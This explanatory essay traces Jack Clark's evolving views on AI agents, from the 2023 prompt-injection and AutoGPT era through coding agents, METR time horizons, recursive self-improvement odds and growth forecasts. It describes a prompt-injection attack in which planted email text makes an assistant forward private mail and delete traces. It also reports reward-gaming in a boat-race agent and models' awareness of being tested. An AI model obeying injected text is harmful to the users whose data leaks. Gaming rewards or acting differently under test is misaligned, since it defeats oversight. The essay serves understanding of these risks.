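# Jack Clark on AI agents and the shift from chatbots to autonomous systems

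## Clark and the first language-model agents, 2023 to 2024

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and was its head of policy for years. Between 2023 and 2025 he often wrote and spoke about AI agents, which are language models that have tools and a goal and take many steps on their own before returning to the user. Chatbots, which came first, answer one message at a time and act only through their text. Clark had views on how the move from chatbots to agents would affect work, security and regulation. He also had a stake in it, since Anthropic sells agents.

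He came to the subject as a reporter. According to an old biography at the technology publisher O'Reilly, he covered distributed systems for The Register, then AI for Bloomberg and BusinessWeek, before he joined OpenAI. Longterm Wiki's *Import AI Newsletter* notes that he became policy director there. He later helped found Anthropic. Throughout, he wrote Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. A typical item summarises somebody else's paper and ends with a comment headed "Why this matters". Apart from prepared remarks such as his United Nations speech of July 2023, most of his early views on agents appear in those comments, a few sentences at a time. The comments are better evidence of what struck him in a given week than of any settled theory.

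### How an agent works

Many people first encountered AI agents in the spring of 2023 through AutoGPT, a free program built around a language model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained at the time that a user gave AutoGPT one high-level goal, and the model then wrote a plan and carried it out step by step. A chatbot, by contrast, waits for a new prompt after each answer.

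Suppose a user wants a summary of a report stored somewhere in a folder. The software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, first sends the model the goal and a list of permitted commands. The model can only produce text, so it writes a command to list the files in the folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the file names to its record of the task, and sends the whole record back. The model writes a command to open the most likely file, and the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the record. The model then writes the summary and a command to save it. The scaffold saves the file and confirms that the save worked, and the model signals that the job is over. With a chatbot, the user would have had to find the file, paste it in and save the answer.

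An agent can make a mistake on any pass through this loop, and an early mistake spoils the steps that follow. If it opens the wrong file, for example, even a good summary of that file is useless. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and the chance of success falls below 50% at the fourteenth step. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time, and the chance doesn't fall below 50% until the sixty-ninth step. Small gains in reliability therefore make much longer tasks possible.

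This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its errors and tries again. Agents rarely did so in early 2023. The Center for AI Safety listed poor long-term planning and repeated mistakes among the weaknesses of AutoGPT and similar agents.

### Hypnotism and automated science

In the issue he published on 17 April 2023, Clark discusses two consequences of giving a language model the power to act. He does not mention AutoGPT, although interest in it was high at the time.

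In *Import AI 325*, Clark took up a warning from the programmer Simon Willison about a security problem called prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as if its user had written it. Willison's example was an assistant with access to a person's email. A stranger sends a message containing instructions to forward private emails and delete the traces. The assistant has to read the message to do its job, and the model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's as one run of text. A chatbot is likely to respond to such text with nothing worse than a strange answer, but an agent may send the private emails to the stranger.

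Willison suggested letting users see the assembled prompts, so that they could at least spot an attack. Clark pointed out that exposed prompts might help attackers too. He compared the problem to confidence tricks and hypnosis, and said that making models robust could be "as difficult as making people have inbuilt defenses against hypnotism". He thought it possible, "but very subtle". The comparison was shrewd because attackers persuade the model in ordinary language, which a conventional software patch does not prevent.

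The same issue covered an automated chemist built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who had connected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to web search, a documentation reader, a code runner and laboratory equipment, all directed by a planning module. The system worked out the first step in making ibuprofen. It also complied with some of the dangerous requests the researchers tested, and they called on AI companies to add guardrails. Clark saw the system as an early version of science at "machine speed", in which software would set up experiments, analyse the results and choose what to try next. He called the prospect full of promise and potential misuse.

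Clark usually closes an issue with a short piece of fiction. In that week's story, two executives agree a merger in about ten minutes, saying perhaps a hundred words each while their agents negotiate thousands of pages of terms. The executives have set the goals and walk-away points beforehand, and they speak only when the agents alert them to an ambiguity. Later agent products would aim for the same division of labour.

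### Augmentation engines and automated colleagues

By the autumn Clark could connect such ideas to a test called SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and must write a patch. The testers apply the patch and run the project's own tests to see whether it works.

In the first results, Claude 2, made by Clark's own company, resolved only 1.96% of the problems when a search program chose which files it saw, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files. GPT-4, tested on a quarter of the problems, resolved none with the search program and 1.74% with the right files. These models were not yet full agents, because they wrote patches but could not run and correct them. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 344*, dated 16 October, called the test "reassuringly hard" and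 told readers that fully automated software engineers would take a while.

Clark distinguished "fully automated colleagues" from "augmentation engines". The systems of the time were augmentation engines, tools that helped people do their work. If a model scored much higher on SWE-bench ("perhaps 90% would do it"), he wrote, one could imagine automating some of the work outright, with models reviewing code and answering requests, "no human required".

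Clark's statement is unusually easy to check, and models have since passed his 90% mark. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 had a score of 95.0% in June 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. It is less clear that 90% was the right threshold, because the test consists of small, well-specified repairs, and a model can complete nearly all of them while still being unable to do much of software engineering. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that the company's newer model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a harder coding test.

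Other researchers were studying what agents might do without anyone's permission. ARC Evals, soon renamed METR, tested models for dangerous abilities and had public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first public report concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles in the wild. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) was the paper version, released that December. The researchers built four agents from existing models and simple scaffolds, and gave them 12 tasks that an agent with this ability would need to manage. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones.

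That was reassuring about 2023, but Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out the ability in near-future agents, and that further training of the same models might produce much more competent agents.

At about the same time, in *Import AI 353*, Clark was more impressed by what a scaffold could get out of a model. His example was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best go back to the model for improvement. It had found new results in mathematics and computer science. Clark took this as a sign that AI systems were "already powerful enough to serve as automated scientists", but cautioned that the method works only where a program can check the answer, and that nobody knows how to score many of the most important problems. He also complained that "no one has figured out the right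 interface to AI". He was using text, voice and images, and found none very satisfying.

### Time horizons

The number of tasks an agent completes out of 12 is a poor guide to how far it is from doing a day's work. METR later used a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid people to do each task, with extra for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It then gave the same tasks to the models. A one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate means that a model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may need far less time, or more.

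On this scale, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

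The trend in time horizons is more certain than any individual horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, though the horizons themselves did change. If the timings were consistently off by as much as individual people differ from one another, a horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of five working days could be anywhere from about two to more than eleven.

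The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The week-long figure applies to work with a checkable answer. Faisal reports that the same models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement, which is close to the limit Clark had noticed in FunSearch.

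### Operating a computer from the screen

The agents of 2023 mostly worked by typing commands, but much software requires looking at a screen and clicking. Computer use means that a model works through the screen, as most people do, by receiving screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions.

Clark was following the idea of AI agents well before Anthropic had an agent product. In early 2024, he discussed Adept, a start-up training models to read software interfaces, in *Import AI 358*. "AI systems don't understand computers", he wrote. He compared a model to somebody in a pitch-black room who receives oddly shaped sculptures and has to learn, by electric shocks, which ones to send back. He suggested that models like Adept's might give AI systems better intuitions about the digital world that people use.

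Clark (2024) reported in *Import AI 369* on 15 April that people could complete 72.36% of the tasks in OSWorld, while the best AI model completed 12.24%. The benchmark has 369 tasks on an ordinary Ubuntu desktop, such as colouring the weekends red in a calendar or removing the subtitles from a video. Models struggled with tasks that required clicking around the screen, but they already beat people on a narrow group of tasks that a typed command can complete, such as forcing a program to close.

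Clark took OSWorld as a sign of a move towards "AI systems that lurk in the background", always on and waiting for arbitrary tasks. He thought an AI layer might eventually become the main way people use computers, much as windows and icons had mostly replaced the command line. Six months earlier, he had similarly treated SWE-bench, a test that models were failing, as the outline of a future product. This is a sensible way to anticipate what companies will build, though it doesn't show when they will build it.

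Anthropic released a computer-use feature in October 2024. *Developing a computer use model*, which is the company's account and not a statement by Clark, describes a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that looks at a screenshot, counts how many pixels the cursor has to travel, and clicks. Anthropic had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. The model would also retry when it hit an obstacle. On the day of the release, Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, found that developers had to supply their own computer, which stayed under their control while they sent Claude text and screenshots.

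On OSWorld the model scored 14.9%. The next-best system that worked from the screen alone scored 7.7%, and Anthropic put human performance at 70 to 75%. The company acknowledged that Claude was slow, made many mistakes, could not drag or zoom, and could miss anything that appeared only briefly between screenshots. During one demonstration it accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone.

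Prompt injection was now a product risk, because a web page in a screenshot can contain instructions to the model. Anthropic told its testers to take precautions. It argued that releasing the skill early, while models were too weak to need the company's stricter safeguards, was better than adding it later to a much more dangerous system. That argument is reasonable if the extra time leads to a remedy, but the announcement included none for prompt injection, eighteen months after Clark's remark about hypnotism.

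Scores have since passed the human level on the original tasks. The figure most comparable to the 14.9% is the 86.0% that Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. That result is from a revised version of the test, also without extra channels into the software. Anthropic now reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a newer test, compared with 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The 89.3% covers only tasks that need no internet connection and includes partial credit.

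The original tasks were easy by office standards. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* review found that most take a person a few minutes and fewer than ten clicks or entries. The newer tasks are longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, again with partial credit, at roughly 40 minutes a task. On such long tasks, partial credit can hide a lot of unfinished work. In one run on Steel's public leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 earned 68% with partial credit but fully completed only 31% of the tasks. The completion rate is the more telling measure for the always-on assistant Clark imagined, which would work while its owner does something else.

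## How his view changed as coding agents came into use in 2025

Until 2025 Clark mostly judged agents from other people's papers. Then his own colleagues began working with them. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that reads, writes, runs and corrects software. It can run a patch and try another if the first fails, whereas the models in the first SWE-bench results could only write the patch.

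### Two interviews in March 2025

In March, Politico asked Clark for an underrated big idea. He replied that AI systems with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. They would also be able to use software interfaces, reason on their own about complex tasks for extended periods, and operate drones or robots. He described this as a notion that "we" have, so it was presumably Anthropic's forecast as well as his own. In a separate statement, he promised that he and the company would be "more forthright" in 2025 about how fast powerful systems were arriving.

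In his blog post *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, Willison wrote that he tends to ignore claims about the future with this much hype, especially from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence American policy. He took Clark more seriously than most such sources because of Clark's newsletter. Both his suspicion of such claims and his greater trust in Clark seem right. A forecast of Nobel-level machines helps a company with investors and lawmakers whether or not it is true. But Clark had spent years publishing dated judgements that anyone could check, some of them unflattering to his employer, such as his report of Claude 2's poor showing on SWE-bench. That record is good evidence that he believes what he writes, but weaker evidence that his predictions are accurate.

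On 28 March Clark recorded an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published as Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). He described himself as a pessimist who had become an optimist "through repeated beatings over the head of scale", and admitted that he had "consistently underestimated AI progress". He gave the example of Anthropic, where people had been saying in 2024 that Claude would soon do most of the company's coding. By March 2025 the company was on its way there, and this still felt surprising even though internal documents had predicted it for about that time. Clark thought few people outside the AI companies had written down predictions about AI and watched them fail, so few had learned to adjust.

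Clark did not revise all his views. He told Cowen that AI researchers always underrate the physical world, and cited a new paper on robot hands in which the best success rate was 60%. He said he would not buy a robot butler that could hold his baby 60% of the time. These remarks are in some tension with the Politico forecast, which included drones and robots.

He was less cautious about AI research itself. Three days after the recording, in *Import AI 406*, Clark (2025) covered work by the research organisation Forethought on what would happen if AI systems could do the job of AI researchers. In his headline, he called it likely that AI would automate AI research and set off a "software explosion".

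### The October speech

Clark gave the speech "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in October 2025 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and printed it in his newsletter, *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). It begins with a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark told the audience that in 2025 humanity had turned on the light and found that the shapes were real. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said some people were spending a great deal of money to persuade the public otherwise.

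His main new evidence was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. He said it was excellent at coding and long tasks, but its system card, where Anthropic publishes its test results, also showed a jump in situational awareness. This means signs in a model's behaviour that it recognises what it is or that it is being tested. Clark compared this to a hammer coming off the production line and announcing that it is a hammer. He said he was staring at the pile of clothes in the dark and was "sure it is coming to life".

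That goes well beyond a test result about behaviour. Clark was more cautious in a preface to the printed version. He wrote that his feelings and policy ideas were the same whether a model is self-aware or only acting like a person, because in either case something is happening inside it that nobody can fully explain or predict. In March he had told Cowen that experiments on AI models were still morally closer to experiments on potatoes than on monkeys. Clark did not withdraw that view in the speech, although somebody who heard only the word "creature" could easily think he had.

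In the speech, Clark also described how AI's contribution to AI development had grown. He said AI was useless for this work around 2021 and marginally sped up programmers a couple of years later. By October 2025, he said, the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency", because tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were writing non-trivial parts of the software that would train later models. He said this was not yet self-improving AI, and asked where things would be in one or two years.

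He went further, arguing that a system that helps to design its successor, and is increasingly self-aware, will "surely eventually" begin to think about how it would like to be designed. He conceded that no system did so at the time. Nothing in the speech justifies the "surely", and he then said only that he could not rule it out. He ended by asking the public to force companies like his own to publish more about their systems.

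### A simulation in five minutes

By December Clark had a newborn and little time for AI. In "Silent Sirens, Flashing For Us All", an essay in *Import AI 438*, he describes using Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, one day while his family was asleep. He asked it for a predator-prey simulation that would generate its own landscapes and let the animals find routes across them. Claude Code produced a working program on the first attempt, in about five minutes. A similar program had taken Clark several weeks to write a decade earlier.

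He was teaching himself to program then, so the weeks he took overstate the agent's advantage. He guessed that an experienced hobbyist would need several hours. If that means three, the agent was 36 times as fast. Over the next few hours he asked for a day-night cycle, a database of past runs, and three-dimensional coordinates so he could print sculptures of the results. Claude mostly managed these on the first attempt too. Clark wrote that the code worked, though some of it was "pretty ghastly" and inefficient.

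The essay is mainly about how little of this most people see. Someone who asks a chatbot how to roast a turkey learns almost nothing about what an agent can do, and finding out takes curiosity, money and free time. Clark expected this gap in understanding to widen until, by the summer of 2026, people who worked with the best systems would feel they lived in a parallel world with its own fast-moving AI economy.

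### What changed and what stayed the same

The biggest change over these months was in Clark's evidence. In 2023 he had looked at a benchmark that models were failing and imagined the product that would pass it. By the end of 2025 he was describing how his colleagues spent their working day and how he had spent his own evening. His experience is anecdotal, and his employer sells the tool, but it bears on whether a busy person with an idea ends up with a working program, which SWE-bench did not measure.

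His tone also became more urgent. In October 2023 he had called SWE-bench "reassuringly hard". Two years later he told an audience that he was "deeply afraid", and said he sometimes phoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say he was worried Amodei would continue to be right.

The reasoning behind his view was much older. In the speech, he traced his optimism about the technology to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by using more data and computing power than its rivals. He then cited the Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI's first GPT models. Each time, more computing power brought abilities he had not expected, and he saw no technical barrier to this continuing.

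His fear also went back years. In 2016 he and Amodei published a post at OpenAI about an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in the middle of the course, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark told the conference that a language model trained towards an imperfect measure of helpfulness presents the same problem. His 2023 comparison of prompt injection to hypnotism came from a similar worry, that nobody knows how to make these systems reliably do what people mean.

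### Karpathy's decade of agents

Two weeks after the conference, Andrej Karpathy gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a much less enthusiastic account of the same tools. Karpathy is a founding member of OpenAI and used to run Tesla's self-driving programme. AI companies had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but he thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern you would hire. He argued that nobody was hiring Claude or Codex in that sense because they did not work well enough. In his view, they lacked intelligence, were poor at using computers, and did not learn on the job, so a user could not expect them to remember what they had been told. He thought these problems were solvable and guessed, from long experience in the field, that solving them would take about ten years.

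Karpathy had just written nanochat, a small program that trains a chatbot from start to finish, and had found coding agents of little use for it. They were good at routine code that has many examples online, but in nanochat they kept misreading his unusual design, pushing it back towards the standard one and adding clutter. This matters for Clark's stages because if agents are weakest at code that nobody has written before, they are weakest at the code AI research needs most. A predator-prey simulation is a classic exercise, so Clark's success with one in December doesn't refute Karpathy.

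His second argument came from self-driving cars. An impressive demonstration may work 90% of the time, and he reckoned that each further step, to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. He and Clark disagreed about whether software would be as hard to make reliable. Clark had used the same example with Cowen, but only about the physical world.

Karpathy's complaint was soon out of date for coding. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 20% of his programming through agents in November and about 80% in December. Agents have since also passed the human score on the original computer-use benchmark. His standard, that an agent should be like an employee worth hiring, is much less dated.

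### The Nobel forecast against the record

Clark's forecast to Politico was for late 2026. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in November of that year, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Few Nobel prizewinners in any subject have done anything comparable, so Clark's forecast about intellectual ability came true on time in at least one field.

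In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on more ordinary work. It gave them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

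This is close to Karpathy's test of whether one would hire the agent, and the answer was still no, though that may soon change. In an earlier exercise, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% by October 2026, and that the best score rose by 17 points with the next round of models.

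A model can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis yet fail to plan a research project to a think tank's satisfaction, because a program can check a proof but not a research plan. Clark had noticed this limit in FunSearch in 2023 but left it out of the Politico forecast. Compared with a Nobel Prize winner, the models still fall short in judging what is worth doing.

### How far AI has sped up AI research

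The stages in the October speech are harder to test, because the companies hold most of the evidence. OpenAI published some of it in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

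Clark's third stage, in which AI improves parts of the next AI with increasing autonomy, describes this well. The numbers are also much lower than one would expect from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Unlike the tidy, self-contained tasks in benchmarks, real tasks depend on half-documented systems and on what colleagues know. OpenAI's percentages are also biased, because staff choose which tasks to hand over. If they hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the success rate will understate the improvement.

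Google DeepMind was more sceptical in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the laboratory credited an unusually good result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

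The two reports can both be accurate. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a research group's time and that agents make it eight times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the group works only about 1.8 times as fast overall (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8)). Even if coding took no time, the group would work only twice as fast. OpenAI made a similar concession in September, when it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

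Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. In June 2026 the company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In a later report that Anthropic commissioned, METR estimated that the company had made about two years' progress in one, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. That would be a real speedup, but much less than eightfold. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR considered the estimate substantially uncertain and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, the situation that made Willison wary.

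DeepMind had the same commercial reasons to boast, so its October report deserves extra weight. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, weakened that case somewhat by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November.

### Clark's odds on recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" properly means AI systems doing the work of building their more capable successors, though people use the term for anything from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them. In *Import AI 455*, published in May, Clark (2026) considers a strict version, in which a frontier model trains its own successor with no human involvement. He gives this about a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and, if pressed, 30% for 2027. Those figures imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028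 if it has not happened by the end of 2027.

He called this a reluctant view and based it on public evidence. Besides SWE-bench and METR's time horizons, he relied on tests of the separate skills that AI research requires:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench, hardest tasks) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
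| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the last of these. Models did worse at training a small untuned model to perform better. The best scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had tuned.

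The argument depends on Clark's view that AI research is largely a matter of making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He thinks brilliant ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If so, uncreative systems can still advance the field, only more slowly. AI had produced few such ideas, which Clark gave as one reason not to expect full automation in 2027. Six months later the Riemann proof weakened that reason, at least for mathematics.

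His case was weaker for the routine work. In May he wrote that people could trust AI systems to work alone on jobs that would take a person tens of hours, and that many of a researcher's tasks, which take a few hours, were within that range. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks, and a system that builds its successor alone has to complete thousands of tasks of that length.

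The essay returns to the old worry about control with a calculation. If a method for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions is 99.9% accurate, and each generation of AI builds the next, the accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate uncorrected, which is roughly the situation if people are no longer involved in the process.

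Clark's language has become stronger since May. In June he told Axios that AI progress was going to speed up (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). In October, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quoted him on "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job". In a lecture at the same meetings the next day, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he declared that "the singularity is here". He meant that AI had begun to speed up science as a whole, including its own development, which is a looser claim than the one he had put odds on. He has also said what would count against the stricter claim. If no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he wrote in May, the current approach to AI probably has some fundamental deficiency, and people will have to invent a way past it.

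## What he expected agents to do to work and growth

Clark's forecasts for the economy were much more modest than his forecasts for AI. In March 2025, he told Politico to expect Nobel-level systems within two years. That same month, he predicted that American growth would stay in single digits. He expected agents to transform the work of people who learned to direct them, but he expected the economy as a whole to change slowly.

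### Growth of 3 to 5%

On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Clark how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years. Clark's low estimate was 3% a year and his high estimate was 5%. Cowen put the recent average at 2.2%. Clark knew that other people gave higher numbers, and Cowen said he heard 20 and 30% all the time and found them absurd.

Clark expected part of the economy to grow extremely fast, but from a small base, while large sectors such as healthcare adopted AI slowly. His doubts about robots also lowered his growth forecast, because researchers moving from software to the physical world had repeatedly met "10,000 problems that they thought were paper cuts". He said he would be wrong if AI could build and automate factories at a surprisingly high compounding rate. He put the chance of no extra growth below 1%, because coding agents were already so useful. That outcome would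 take something like a war over Taiwan, or rules as restrictive as those on nuclear power.

A small sector doesn't raise overall growth much at first, even if it grows quickly. If a sector makes up 5% of output and grows by 30% a year, it adds 1.5 percentage points to national growth in the first year (0.05 × 30). If everything else grows at 2%, the whole economy grows by 3.4%, near the bottom of Clark's range.

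Over ten years, though, the same arithmetic is a problem for Clark's forecast. The fast sector takes up more of the economy each year, so national growth would pass 5% in the fifth year and 12% in the eleventh. The forecast works only if something holds the sector back. Its growth might slow as it runs into the problems he listed, or its prices might fall so quickly that its share of spending barely rises. If software becomes ten times cheaper and people use five times as much of it, they spend half as much on it, and slower sectors such as nursing make up more of the economy. Clark gave Cowen the first reason but not the second.

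### Why the forecasts differ

Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He and Clark differed mainly over institutions. Cowen thought most of the government would be among the last places to adopt powerful AI, and couldn't see how a department would replace half its staff. Clark thought governments might move faster than Cowen expected, and anticipated more resistance from large, established companies.

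The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put even more weight on slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and argue that its economic effects will take decades, because organisations have to change how they work, however quickly the models improve. Clark made the same comparison on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in June 2026. He said that old factories had only put in light bulbs, and that electricity transformed the economy once a new generation of factories was designed around it. He differs from Narayanan and Kapoor over how soon companies designed around AI will matter.

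Forecasts of 20 to 30% growth assume that AI can replace nearly all human labour, including physical labour, and that machines can then build more machines. Clark had named this as what would prove him wrong.

Two economists have since given estimates close to his. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, appeared on Odd Lots with Clark, and The Transcript Desk published an edited version as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. McCrory's team estimates how much time Claude saves on each kind of task, weights the savings by each task's importance in the economy, and adds them up. They estimate that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade, if its present uses take that long to spread. *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that Jason Furman,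 a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

The table adds each estimate to Cowen's 2.2%, assuming that people work about as many hours as they otherwise would.

| Forecast | US growth per year | Years for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2.2% | 32 |
| Cowen | 2.7% | 26 |
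| Clark, low | 3% | 23 |
| Furman | 3.2% | 22 |
| McCrory | 4% | 18 |
| Clark, high | 5% | 14 |
| The forecasts Cowen called absurd | 20 to 30% | 3 to 4 |

Clark's range looks cautious only when compared with the last row of the table. Sustained growth of 5% would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States.

### Manager nerds

Clark told Cowen that Silicon Valley was entering "the era of the manager nerds". He said that people who could manage fleets of agents would become incredibly powerful, and that some start-ups already had very few employees because coding agents did so much of the work. If he is right, deciding what to build and how to divide up the work will matter more than being able to write code.

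In December 2025 he found support for this in a study of ARTEMIS, a scaffold for finding security flaws. As Clark described it, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI had ten security professionals and several agents search a real university network of about 8,000 machines. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor hands out work to any number of sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task, and a separate module triages the results. Clark reported that it performed as well as the professionals, and that some versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a person. He concluded that a scaffold "basically serves as a proxy for a management structure", so people who are good at managing people should be good at getting more out of AI.

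The study supports this less strongly than it appears to. Three rival scaffolds found nothing, but two of them, including Claude Code, had refused the task, so their scores don't show the value of good management. The third, Incalmo, is a better example because it stalled early on a rigid plan. The $18 also covers only running the system, and a customer would still have to pay someone to check the findings and fix the flaws.

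Clark described managing his own agents in "My agents are working. Are yours?", a January 2026 essay that opens *Import AI 441*. Before a dawn hike, he set several research agents to work. When he got back into phone range, he had reports on progress towards machine intelligence, the price of solar panels, and the forces for and against putting seatbelts in cars. He reckoned that each would have taken him about a week. On another day, while he was writing the essay, Claude built a search tool for his newsletter archive in under an hour, a task he had been trying to get Claude to help with for years.

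He also admitted feeling guilty when he played with his toddler and had no agents running. He planned to build "lieutenant agents" next, which would hand out work to other agents while he slept.

Furman (2026), who doesn't sell agents as Clark does, makes a similar claim about the Council of Economic Advisers, which he used to run. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, he estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 staff did in his time. This is a thought experiment, and many of his friends and former colleagues disliked an earlier version of it. He distinguishes between reproducing the council's past work and working out what it should do next, which he considers more important.

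### Checking the work

A blogger who writes as thinkingaides replied to the January essay in *24/7 Agents?*, a post drafted with help from Claude. The blogger objected that Clark had his priorities backwards. Clark already had more output than he could check, the blogger argued, so he should use his lieutenant agents to verify the other agents' work rather than delegate more. As an example of what can go wrong, the blogger cited Clark's report that Google had applied a training method to its frontier models, when the paper said the researchers had used only smaller ones. The blogger assumes that Clark had trusted an agent's summary. There is no evidence of that, and people also misread papers on their own, but the general objection is a good one. Clark says in the essay how long the reports would have taken him to write, but not how long they took to check.

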